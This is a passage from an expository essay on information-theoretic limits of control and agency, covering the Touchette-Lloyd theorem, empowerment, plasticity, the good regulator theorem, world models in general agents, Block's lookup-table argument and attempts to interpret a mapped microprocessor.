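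5. It follows that H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B. The difference H(X) − H(X|A) is I(X;A), which gives the theorem.

Some controllers reach the limit. Suppose a controller can flip a bit or leave it alone. Neither action by itself makes the bit more predictable, so B is zero. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a controller with a perfect sensor can flip every 1 and so remove the whole bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the final bit will be 1 in 10% of cases, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. The controller has removed 0.53 bits, which is exactly the amount of information the sensor's reading contains about the initial state.

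B can also be negative, as it can in a chaotic system, where small uncertainties grow. If uncertainty about the system's position doubles at every step whatever the controller does, a blind policy loses at least one bit per step. A controller then needs at least one bit per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd tested this kind of limit in simulations of the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic sequences of numbers.

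### Guessing a string of five bits

*Proof Explained* applies the theorem to a game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five bits, all equally likely, and a policy submits a string of its own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The goal is to make the output as predictable as possible.

To find B, suppose a blind policy always submits 11111. (Submitting strings at random does no better.) The computer then outputs 00000 if it picked either 00000 or 11111, and outputs every other string unchanged. The policy can only remove uncertainty about which of those two strings the computer picked, which is at most one bit. It removes the whole bit if the computer picks only 00000 and 11111, each half the time, so B is 1 bit.

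Now suppose that a policy sees the first four bits of the computer's string, copies them, and always submits 1 as the fifth.

- If the computer's string ends in 1, as half of them do, the policy matches it and the output is 00000.
- If the string ends in 0, it comes out unchanged. One of these 16 strings is 00000 itself.

The output is therefore 00000 with probability 17/32, and each of 15 other strings with probability 1/32. Its entropy is (17/32) log₂(32/17) + 15 × (1/32) × 5 ≈ 2.83 bits.

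The policy has cut the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. A blind policy might have removed 1 of those bits, so someone who saw only the strings before and after could be certain that the policy's actions share at least 1.17 bits with the initial state. They actually share 4 bits, because the first four bits can be read exactly from the submitted string.

The table gives the same calculation for policies that see different numbers of bits and submit 1 for each bit they can't see.

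| Bits seen | Final entropy | Entropy removed | Information the theorem guarantees | True mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

A policy that sees three bits removes less than one bit, so for all the theorem shows, it might be blind.

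An observer who also records the policy's actions can guarantee more information by stopping at step 3 of the proof. If she sees the four-bit policy submit 10111, for instance, she knows that the output is either 00000 or 10110. On average, her remaining uncertainty H(Y|A) is 0.94 bits, which raises the guaranteed information to 5 − 0.94 − 1 = 3.06 bits. However, *Proof Explained* points out that anyone who knows the policy's actions can probably calculate the mutual information directly.

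Someone who can see only the environment can still get a better estimate by changing the game. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the four-bit policy matches every string. Another option is to penalize wrong guesses by having the computer output a random string other than 00000 when the strings don't match. A blind policy then can't remove any entropy, so B falls to zero.

| After a wrong guess | Computer picks from | Entropy before | Entropy after | B | Information guaranteed |
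|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String unchanged | All 32 strings | 5 | 2.83 | 1 | 1.17 |
| String unchanged | The 16 ending in 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Random string | All 32 strings | 5 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Random string | The 16 ending in 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The policy is the same in every row, and it always has 4 bits of mutual information with the initial state.

The theorem would be false if it compared a sighted policy with the best blind policy for the same starting distribution, though that comparison might seem fairer. Suppose wrong guesses give random strings and the computer picks either 11110 or 11111, each half the time. A policy that sees the last bit always guesses right and reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0. The best blind policy guesses one of the two strings and is wrong half the time, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48. The sighted policy therefore does 3.48 bits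 better, though it has used only one bit of information.

The theorem also doesn't work in reverse, because a policy may have information and not use it well. In the original game, a policy could see all five bits and submit the opposite of each. Its actions would contain five bits of information about the string but never match it, so the policy would remove no entropy. Someone who knew only that the actions contained those five bits of information couldn't tell whether the policy would win every time or never.

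To win, a policy needs both information about the current string and actions that suit the rules of the game. The theorem measures only information about the current state. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures what an optimal policy reveals about the rules by which its environment changes.

### Aiming at a goal

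Removing entropy is often a poor measure of success, because which outcome a policy produces usually matters more than how predictable that outcome is. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with suggesting in 2013 how to extend the theorem to more general cost functions. In 2026 a fellow at Dovetail Research, the group where Harwood and Altair work, extended the theorem to goals expressed as probability distributions.

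The extension measures how far a policy is from its goal by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the goal gives an outcome *y* the probability G(*y*) and the policy produces it with probability P(*y*), the divergence is

Σ G(*y*) log₂(G(*y*)/P(*y*)).

A policy's distance from the goal is zero if its outcomes have exactly the probabilities in the goal, and it grows as the policy gives less probability to the outcomes that the goal favours. The new theorem compares the actual policy with the best policy that lacks the information in question. The actual policy can be closer to the goal by at most the mutual information between action and initial state, plus a correction term that disappears if the policy meets the goal exactly.

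In one of the fellow's examples, the original theorem doesn't show that a successful agent knows anything about the weather. It rains half the time, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. It succeeds only if it goes out with an umbrella when it rains or without one when it doesn't. A blind agent that always stays at home fails every time, so its outcome is perfectly predictable and it removes the full bit of entropy in the weather, which makes B equal to 1. An agent that always succeeds also removes one bit, which is no more than B.

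Under the new theorem, staying at home counts as failure. An agent that doesn't look outside does best by tossing a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. It then succeeds half the time in either weather, so its divergence from the goal of certain success is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. An agent that always succeeds has a divergence of zero, so it must have at least one bit of information about the weather.

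The theorem needs a correction term because an agent can improve on tossing a coin by more bits than it has information. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a divergence of log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.01 bits, which is 0.99 bits better than tossing a coin. But an agent that mistakes the weather 1% of the time succeeds this often with only 0.92 bits of information.

The new theorem is also easier to apply, because a step-by-step method can approximate the performance of the best uninformed policy, whereas finding B can require searching every starting distribution. The fellow relied considerably on language models for the proofs, so it would be sensible to wait for others to check them.

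### Empowerment

The Touchette-Lloyd theorem starts with what a policy achieves, whereas empowerment, a measure Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, concerns what an agent could achieve. In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can produce. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions A to its later observation O, which is the maximum of the mutual information I(A;O) over all probability distributions for A.

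Suppose a robot stands on a three-by-three grid and observes which square it is on. It can stay put or move up, down, left or right. If a wall blocks a move, the robot stays where it is. From the centre, the five actions lead to five different squares. From a corner, walls block two of the moves, so the robot can end up on only three squares.

In a deterministic case like this one, the action determines the observation, so H(O|A) is zero and I(A;O) equals H(O). This is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, as Csaky (2026) proves in the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment*.

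| Robot's square | Reachable in one step | Empowerment | Reachable in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits | 9 | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | 7 | log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits |
| Corner | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits | 6 | log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits |

If a robot in the corner chose its five actions equally often, it would stay put three times in five, and the mutual information between its action and its next position would be 1.37 bits. This would rise to 1.58 bits if the robot chose its actions so that the three outcomes were equally likely. Empowerment is calculated with the probabilities that maximize the mutual information, even if the robot never chooses its actions that way.

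Empowerment measures how much an agent can control, not how many things might happen to it. If a fault made the robot move at random regardless of the action it chose, a robot starting in the centre could still end up on any of five squares, but its empowerment would be zero. Likewise, Kenny has no empowerment over the colour of the card he draws from his pack.

Empowerment also depends on what the calculation takes as known. Suppose someone makes one attempt at the working combination lock, which will end up either open or shut. If the calculation uses the lock's actual code, 471, it measures what she is physically able to do. She can produce either outcome, so her empowerment over the shackle is 1 bit. If the calculation instead treats every code as equally likely, as she does, it measures what she can do on purpose. Each setting of the dials then has the same 1/1,000 probability of opening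 the lock, so her choice doesn't affect the odds and her empowerment is zero.

Empowerment gives every distinguishable outcome equal weight. A switch that controls a bedside lamp and one that controls a town's water supply each provide one bit. Csaky shows that an agent can have any amount of empowerment over something irrelevant while learning nothing about what matters for its task. A robot might control a light switch without finding out whether a hidden latch is open. Conversely, an agent can know the state of its surroundings perfectly and be unable to affect them.

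### Plasticity

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterpart to empowerment called plasticity, which is how much an agent's observations influence its later actions. An agent that follows the same routine whatever it observes has no plasticity.

Abel and colleagues measure both quantities with a generalisation of directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. For *n* rounds in which an agent acts and then observes, the directed information from actions to observations is

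Σᵢ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures, in bits, how much knowing the agent's actions so far improves a prediction of the next observation when the earlier observations are already known. Directed information from observations to actions is similar, except that it counts only observations made before each action. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the directed information in the two directions adds up to the mutual information between the sequences of actions and observations.

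An agent's empowerment and plasticity therefore can't both be as high as possible. Abel and colleagues proved that their sum never exceeds a limit, *m*, which depends on the number of possible actions and observations and on how long the interaction lasts. With two possible actions and two possible observations, ten rounds allow at most 10 bits. Two simple agents come close to opposite extremes:

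- One agent tosses a coin each round to decide whether a lamp should be on, sets the lamp accordingly and observes it. It has 10 bits of empowerment and no plasticity.
- The other agent watches a lamp that goes on and off at random and copies whatever the lamp did last. It has no empowerment and 9 bits of plasticity, because it has to act once before it has seen anything.

An agent with little plasticity and little empowerment can still increase both, according to Hadi's account of a talk by Abel, also called *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. Hadi describes two small experiments with simulated agents that learned which of two slot machines to play. Agents that chose entirely at random had no plasticity, since nothing they observed affected what they did. Agents that started with high estimates of what both machines would pay had more empowerment than agents that started with low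 estimates, which tended to stick to one machine.

These figures describe the influence a particular agent has, whereas Klyubin's measure describes the influence it could have. Philippe Capdepuy called these two kinds of influence actual and potential empowerment. A robot that always stays in the centre of the grid has no actual empowerment, but its potential empowerment is 2.32 bits. In a deterministic world, every deterministic agent with a known starting point has zero actual empowerment, however much it could do, because its actions and observations are fully predictable and so share no information.

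Csaky describes a similar limit for agents that interact with the world only through one interface. If the record of what passes through the interface can hold only *b* bits, the agent's influence on the world and the evidence that affects its actions add up to at most *b* bits.

### Information that keeps a system going

A bacterium's internal state may share information with many features of its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed in 2018 that information is meaningful to a system, or "semantic", if it helps the system continue to exist. To identify this information, they imagine scrambling some of the correlations between the system and its environment, letting both run on, and comparing how well the system maintains itself with how well it would have done without the scrambling. They measure self-maintenance by how low the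 system's entropy is after a given time. The semantic information is what remains after scrambling as much as possible without making the system worse at maintaining itself.

Suppose a bacterium's state contains two bits about which of four directions leads to food and one bit about whether a nearby lamp is red or blue. Scrambling the lamp bit doesn't affect the bacterium's survival, but scrambling either of the food bits sends it the wrong way more often, so two of its three bits are semantic information. A rock may last far longer than a bacterium, but it has almost no semantic information, because scrambling what its state reveals about its surroundings would hardly affect how long it lasts.

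### Where the powers come from

These measures may be informative about powers only because the channels they use already include what would happen under each action. Touchette and Lloyd treat each control action as a separate channel, with a table that gives the probability of each final state for each initial state. The table is in effect a list of dispositions, in which the initial state and the action are the stimulus and the final state is the manifestation. Calculating a robot's empowerment from such a table summarises in one number what the table already gives case by case. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's experiment likewise requires knowing how a system would behave from a starting point it never had.

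We can test this suggestion by changing only the channel. Suppose two identical robots have stood still in the centre of identical grids all day, and then someone surrounds one of them with glass walls that it can't detect. Both robots have the same program, memory and log of actions and observations, so any measure computed from these alone is the same for both. But the robot without walls has an empowerment of 2.32 bits, because it could stay where it is or move to any of four other squares, while the walled-in robot could only stay where it is and has an empowerment of zero.

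Statistics about how things usually go together are not enough to measure a power. A falling barometer improves a forecast of the next day's weather, so there is directed information from the barometer to the weather. Yet nobody can cause a storm by pushing the needle down. Abel acknowledged in his talk that one thing can carry information about another without causing it. A channel measures a power only if it shows what would happen if someone *set* the needle, and a record of readings and storms doesn't include that.

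Simple facts about a system's form set some limits on what it can do, even if we don't know the channel from its actions to their effects. A heater that can only be on or off has two actions, so each choice it makes can share at most one bit of information with the state of the room. By the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, each choice can therefore remove at most one bit more entropy than the best policy that ignores the room's state, whatever the room is like. Abel and colleagues' limit *m* also depends only on the number of actions and observations and the length of the interaction. These are only upper limits, so a heater with many settings still has no power over the temperature if none of them affects the room.

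On the grid, the channel does follow from form, since the positions of the walls and the laws of motion determine where each of the robot's moves would lead. But the channel has to be derived before any measure of information can be applied to it, and deriving it can take a lot of work. With five actions, there are about 9.5 × 10¹³ sequences of 20 moves. On a grid, one can avoid trying them all by tracking which of the nine squares the robot could have reached after each move. That shortcut is not available in an environment with too many states to list, and the capacity of the channel may be as hard to calculate as the behaviour of the programs and devices that make up the environment.

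## What an agent's powers reveal about its form

We can also try to infer an agent's form from its powers. Seeing a lock open at 471 and on no other code is not enough to establish whether it contains three notched cams or a row of magnets, because either could produce that behavior. More impressive powers, such as holding a conversation or reaching many different goals, might narrow down what is inside a system much further.

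### A table of conversations

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one be intelligent, because they process information differently. Block called this doctrine psychologism and used it to challenge the idea behind Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

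One weakness of the test is that judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removed the judge and considered a stricter definition, under which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He preferred "capacity" to "disposition" because an intelligent being might be paralysed, or have reasons to act stupid.

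Block's counterexample is a machine with a table that gives a sensible reply to every possible remark at each point in any conversation of up to an hour. Shieber (2006) explains in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* that the programmers might choose the replies that Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types something, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply it finds there. It can pass any test of up to an hour, but the intelligence in its replies is Aunt Bertha's, and Block thought the machine itself had "the intelligence of a toaster".

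Block thought an agent could be intelligent without processing information the way humans do. He imagined Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to use quite different mechanisms from ours. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but blames its use of language instead of its inner processes. He compares it to a man who woos a woman with lines someone else whispers to him. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and argues that inner processes don't matter to thought at all. He discusses a version in which a huge Excel workbook replaces a person's brain. Each row of a sheet pairs a possible state of the senses with a signal to the muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. The body would behave as before. For Pelczar, properties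 such as believing something consist in how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, whatever happens in between.

This dispute is about which systems have minds. Both sides can accept that a lookup table and a brain could give a body the same powers, so we can't deduce by logic alone what kind of processing goes on inside a system from the fact that it can hold a conversation.

### The size of the table

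Such a table grows quickly. If the judge could make only ten different remarks at each turn, a table for three turns would need 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies, and a table for twenty turns would need more than 10²⁰. According to Shieber, Block considered this objection and formulated an amended definition that requires an intelligent system to reply sensibly without such exponential growth. But the new condition concerns the system's internal workings, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism.

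Shieber grants that the machine is possible in principle. He argues that a conversation can nevertheless show that a machine isn't one of this kind:

1. The universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. To be safe, he raises this to 10²⁰⁰.
2. English carries about one bit per character, so the number of plausible texts doubles with each extra character. At about 670 characters there are more of them than the universe has room for.
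3. That is about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.
4. A machine that can reply sensibly to anything for a minute therefore can't be relying on a table of all the possibilities.

With 10¹²⁰ bits and no safety margin, about 400 characters would be enough. A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), accounts for communication time and gets a shorter limit than the original estimate.

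A judge can test only a sample of conversations, so Shieber calculates how likely a sample is to mislead. Suppose a machine would reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it does so in more than three quarters of 1,000 conversations drawn at random is about 1 in 10²⁷. The sample must be random because a machine with a table of replies to common openings could do well against judges who tend to ask the same things.

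Block's argument holds as a point about logic, but the size reply holds for machines that could exist, because the full table, like Chalmers's exploding automata, is too large to build. Given the laws of physics, then, the power to converse sensibly on any subject for a minute does imply something about a machine's form, namely that it has some way of producing replies that nobody stored in it. This rules out only one design and leaves a vast range of others. Shieber further assumes that anything that passes without such a table is intelligent.

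### The good regulator theorem

Control theorists have tried to infer something more specific. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, as a thermostat does.

In their theorem, the regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome and is no more complicated than necessary. By the theorem, such a regulator always responds to the same state in the same way.

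To see why, suppose a heating system sometimes responds to a cold morning by heating the house and sometimes by doing nothing. If the two responses lead to different temperatures, the temperature would be more predictable if the system always gave the response that leads to the more common temperature. If they lead to the same temperature, the variation is a needless complication.

Conant and Ashby called the resulting match between states and responses a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the regulator might respond to every state in the same way. A valve that is always shut, for example, keeps the flow through it at zero whatever the supply. The outcome is perfectly predictable and the valve couldn't be simpler, so it is a good regulator by the theorem's standard. Yet its position contains no information about the supply. The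 Touchette-Lloyd theorem avoids this problem by requiring information only from policies that do better than any blind one.

### The internal model principle

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes that modern control theory has a rigorous result, the internal model principle, in place of Conant and Ashby's. For example, suppose a car on cruise control reaches a long hill and needs 10 percentage points more throttle to hold its speed.

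- One controller adds 2 points of throttle for each kilometre per hour below the target speed. The car settles 5 km/h too slow, because at the target speed this controller would add nothing.
- Another controller keeps a running total of the shortfall and sets the throttle according to the total. The total goes on changing until the shortfall is zero. It then stays where it is, and so does the throttle.

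Like the hill, the running total stays constant without further input. If the disturbance were a regular swell rocking a ship, the controller would need a part that oscillates at the same frequency. In both cases, once regulation is perfect, the controller has no error to react to but must still cancel the disturbance exactly, so it has to generate the cancelling signal itself.

The classical principle applies only when the controlled system and the source of the disturbance are both linear, have finitely many variables and follow laws that don't change. The error must also shrink to zero over time, and must still do so if the controlled system changes slightly. Without that last condition, a cruise control could measure the slope and add a precalculated amount of throttle, without keeping a running total of the error. But the amount would be wrong if luggage made the car heavier. Ruffini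 notes that results for nonlinear systems need further assumptions and that no complete equivalent is generally available.

Under these conditions, a power implies a definite feature of form, but that feature can be very modest. The cruise control contains a model of a constant slope, but no model of roads or hills.

Kai Cai and Murray Wonham have a more abstract version that is deterministic but doesn't require linearity. It assumes, among other things, that while regulation is succeeding, the controller's next state depends only on its present one. Suppose a target moves one square to the right at each step around a ring, and a pursuer waits for it to arrive and then moves with it. Once they are together, the pursuer's position and its rule for moving count as an internal model of the target. This is a minimal model, and the conclusion about the controller's form doesn't follow from its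 powers alone, because the assumption about its next state is already a claim about how it works.

### Regulation as compression

Ruffini proposes a version of the regulator theorem in which the regulator need not copy anything. This version uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(*x*), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

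The world W and the regulator R are both programs. R regulates W well if W's output is simpler with R than without it, and Δ is the difference in complexity. R contains a model of W if the two programs share information, which means that W has a shorter description when R is known. The amount they share is M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R).

The main theorem assumes that, before anyone observes anything, each program has a probability that halves with every extra bit of length. After someone observes the regulated output *x*, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most C × 2^(M − Δ), where C is a constant. The proof has four steps, each correct up to a constant:

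1. Given *x*, the probability of a pair is at most 2^(K(*x*) − K(W,R)).
2. By the definition of M, K(W,R) = K(W) + K(R) − M.
3. The world on its own produces the unregulated output, so K(W) is at least as large as that output's complexity, which is K(*x*) + Δ.
4. Substituting these into step 1 gives an exponent of at most M − Δ − K(R), and leaving out K(R) can only make the limit looser.

For example, if the gap is 100 bits and the regulator shares 10 bits with the world, the pair's probability is at most C × 2⁻⁹⁰. Ruffini concludes that regulators sharing little information with their worlds become exponentially less likely as the gap grows.

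This conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because the theorem limits the probability of each pair separately. Suppose the flow through a valve would be a million random bits if the valve were open, and is all zeros when it is shut. The gap is then about a million bits. A program that keeps the valve shut is very short, so it can share only a few bits with any world. Each particular world of this kind is extremely improbable, but there are about 2^1,000,000 of them, one for each possible record of the flow, so together they need not be improbable.

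### An agent that can reach many goals

Without any knowledge of its environment, an agent that can reach many different goals there is harder to build than a device with one job, such as a valve. Researchers have disagreed about whether such an agent needs a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require internal representations. Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, anyone with access to a sufficiently capable agent's policy can use it to learn how the environment works.

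Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. For each state *s*, action *a* and possible next state *s′*, there is a transition probability P that taking *a* in *s* leads to *s′*. These probabilities don't change over time or depend on earlier states. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to be in one of a set of states, or to take one of a set of actions there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these that the agent must complete in order, and several sequences can be joined by "or". A maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of actions, each with the right result, or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

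The agent's policy gives one action for each combination of a goal and a history of what has happened so far. The policy must satisfy a regret bound, which means that for every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

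### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose that a robot on a slippery floor can try to move from one square to the next, and that the move works 70% of the time. Someone who doesn't know this figure can discover it by offering the robot a choice of two goals. For both, the robot has to return to the first square and try the move ten times:

- Under one goal, the move must work at most *r* times.
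- Under the other, it must work more than *r* times.

The robot can't influence whether an attempt works, so it should pursue whichever goal is more likely. Each goal requires a different first action, so that action shows which goal the robot has chosen. The table gives the probabilities for four values of *r*.

| *r* | Works at most *r* times | Works more than *r* times | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
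| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than *r* |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than *r* |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most *r* |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most *r* |

As *r* increases, an optimal robot switches goals at 7. It would switch there only if the probability were between about 65% and 74%. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the range narrows to between about 69.4% and 70.4%. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete model of the environment.

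The answer is less precise for a less competent robot. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose either goal when *r* is 6 or 7, because the worse goal is then more than half as likely as the better one. It could therefore switch a little early or late.

Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table shows this limit for a transition that happens half the time.

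| Goal depth *n* | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model in its policy if it does so for deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the model's error at depth 501 is 0.002, even for an optimal agent. That is twice the probability, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's policy reflects the event at all.

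The theorem also doesn't extend to agents that only have to reach goals at the very next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy, even if optimal, reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, so it makes the same choice whether two actions work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

### Experiments and extensions

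Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in it, using longer records to make agents more competent. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so none satisfied the regret bound with any δ below 1. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall from the best possible success rate stayed within 4%. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, although one kind of small artificial environment is limited evidence.

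The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided δ is less than one half. Some such limit is necessary. When the robot has to choose between "at most *r*" and "more than *r*", the two probabilities add up to 1, so a robot that chooses by tossing a coin succeeds half the time. That is at least half as good as the best policy, and it requires no knowledge of the floor. If δ is less than one half, the robot has to favour the better goal whenever the two probabilities differ enough. The error still shrinks to zero as the goals get deeper, in proportion to 1/√*n*.

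Cifuentes also extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe, and weakens the requirement that the agent be good at every goal of a given depth. The number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. The agent need only be good at a much smaller set of goals, each joining only two sequences, and the error then falls faster, in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

Coping with new goals is different from coping with changes to the environment. Richens and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. In their example, one part of the environment affects another at the same moment. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how often the two parts change together, but when someone interferes with one of them, it also needs to know which affects which.

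### Starting from a policy

A policy specifies what an agent would do for every goal and every history, including those that never arise, so it already describes the agent's dispositions. The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but it does not show what sort of mechanism produces the behaviour.

The same procedure would recover the same transition probabilities from a vast table that listed a good action for every goal and history, though no part of the table predicts anything. The table would contain a world model only in the sense that someone could work one out from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

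The theorem still implies something about form. An agent's program or circuitry determines its policy, so any information in the policy must also be in the program or circuitry. But that information might be spread throughout the agent in a way nobody would recognise.

### The agent-like structure problem

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, wants a theorem about the mechanism itself. He calls the task of proving or disproving one the agent-like structure problem. It concerns systems that steer distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states despite disturbances. The conjecture is that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process, and that this becomes nearly certain as the system gets larger or better at steering.

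Wentworth means that these are separate parts of the system. A search process, for example, receives a problem, returns a plan, and interacts with the rest of the system in almost no other way. He doesn't count the good regulator theorem as a proof of this, because it shows only that a system behaves as if it had such parts. He would also reject a quick disproof based on Rice's theorem, because real agents and their environments are not arbitrary programs.

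Alex Flint argued in reply that the best agents need not have separate parts. He considered an agent that first builds a world model and then searches for a plan, improving both by many small adjustments. A second agent could mix the two jobs. Roughly, it starts with an arbitrary plan and repeatedly samples possible world models, using them and the available data to adjust the plan. It never stores a best model or a set of beliefs about the world. In the long run, though, it should arrive at the same plan as the first agent, and someone reading its machine code might be unable to tell the modelling from the planning.

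One could object that the second agent still handles world models at each step, even if it doesn't keep them. Flint suspected that the two jobs could be entangled further. He also noted that his construction generally needs more computation, and said it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate the two jobs. His agent uses extra computing time much as Block's machine uses extra memory, so any theorem that infers an agent's structure from its performance will probably have to limit both time and memory.

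Flint also described a computer programmed to wait a day and then take over many other machines through a security flaw. It affects much of the world without modelling or planning anything. One response is that its success isn't robust, since it ends when someone fixes the flaw, whereas a real planner could look for another. Another response is that such a computer is very unlikely to exist unless a person with a world model programmed it. But a person is even less likely to arise by chance than a short program, so it is hard to say why the explanation should stop at the programmer.

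### Ruling powers out

If a power requires some inner content, a system without that content lacks the power, but having the content may not be enough. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could learn an accurate world model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly. Results that show what a power requires are therefore better suited to establishing what a system can't do than what it can.

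A program's size is sometimes enough to rule out a power. Suppose an environment has 100 combinations of state and action, and in each the action works either 10% or 90% of the time, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible environments. If an agent satisfies the regret bound with δ = 0.5 for goals up to depth 21, someone can recover each probability from its policy with an error of at most 0.14, which is enough to tell 10% from 90%. No policy can therefore satisfy the bound in two of the environments. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰ programs shorter than 50 bits, so in all but about one in 10¹⁵ of these environments, no program that short satisfies the bound.

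This argument also applies to a short program that learns by trial and error. In the choices that reveal the probabilities, the agent has to commit with its first action, before it has practiced. It might meet the standard after learning, but by then its memory would contain the missing information, so its form would have changed.

An agent's size is easy to measure, but a neural network with billions of parameters has room for a very detailed world model. To rule out a power, an inspector would have to show that the network doesn't contain that model in any form. Richens and colleagues' procedure wouldn't help her search the parameters, because it relies on what the agent would do.

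## Attempts to read powers from chips, brains and neural networks

Anyone inspecting a network with billions of parameters to see whether it contains a world model would need a way to interpret those parameters. Researchers have tried to work out what a computer chip, the brains of worms and flies, and small neural networks do from descriptions of their form. In most of these cases, they had to add something to the description before they could learn much from it.

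### A processor with every transistor mapped

The Apple I ran on the MOS 6502 processor, and an early Atari games console ran on a close variant, the 6507. A group called Visual6502 removed the casing from one of these chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out from the pictures how its 3,510 transistors connect. A transistor is an electrical switch that a signal turns on or off. The chip uses only one type of transistor, and engineers know exactly how it responds to its inputs. Combining that rule with the wiring map produces a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run commercial video games.

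De Kleer and Brown could have accepted this derivation of behaviour from form, because the rule for a transistor contains nothing about games. The derivation also works for any program the chip can run. But someone who only watched the simulation would not learn how a processor works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the methods neuroscientists use on brains could show this. They judged the results against the account that computer science students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers.

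Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and removed transistors one at a time to see which games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each mattered to some of the games but not all. A researcher might conclude that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is specific to that game. Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to circuits that do simple jobs such as adding, and a transistor that only one of these three games needs may well be needed by other games.

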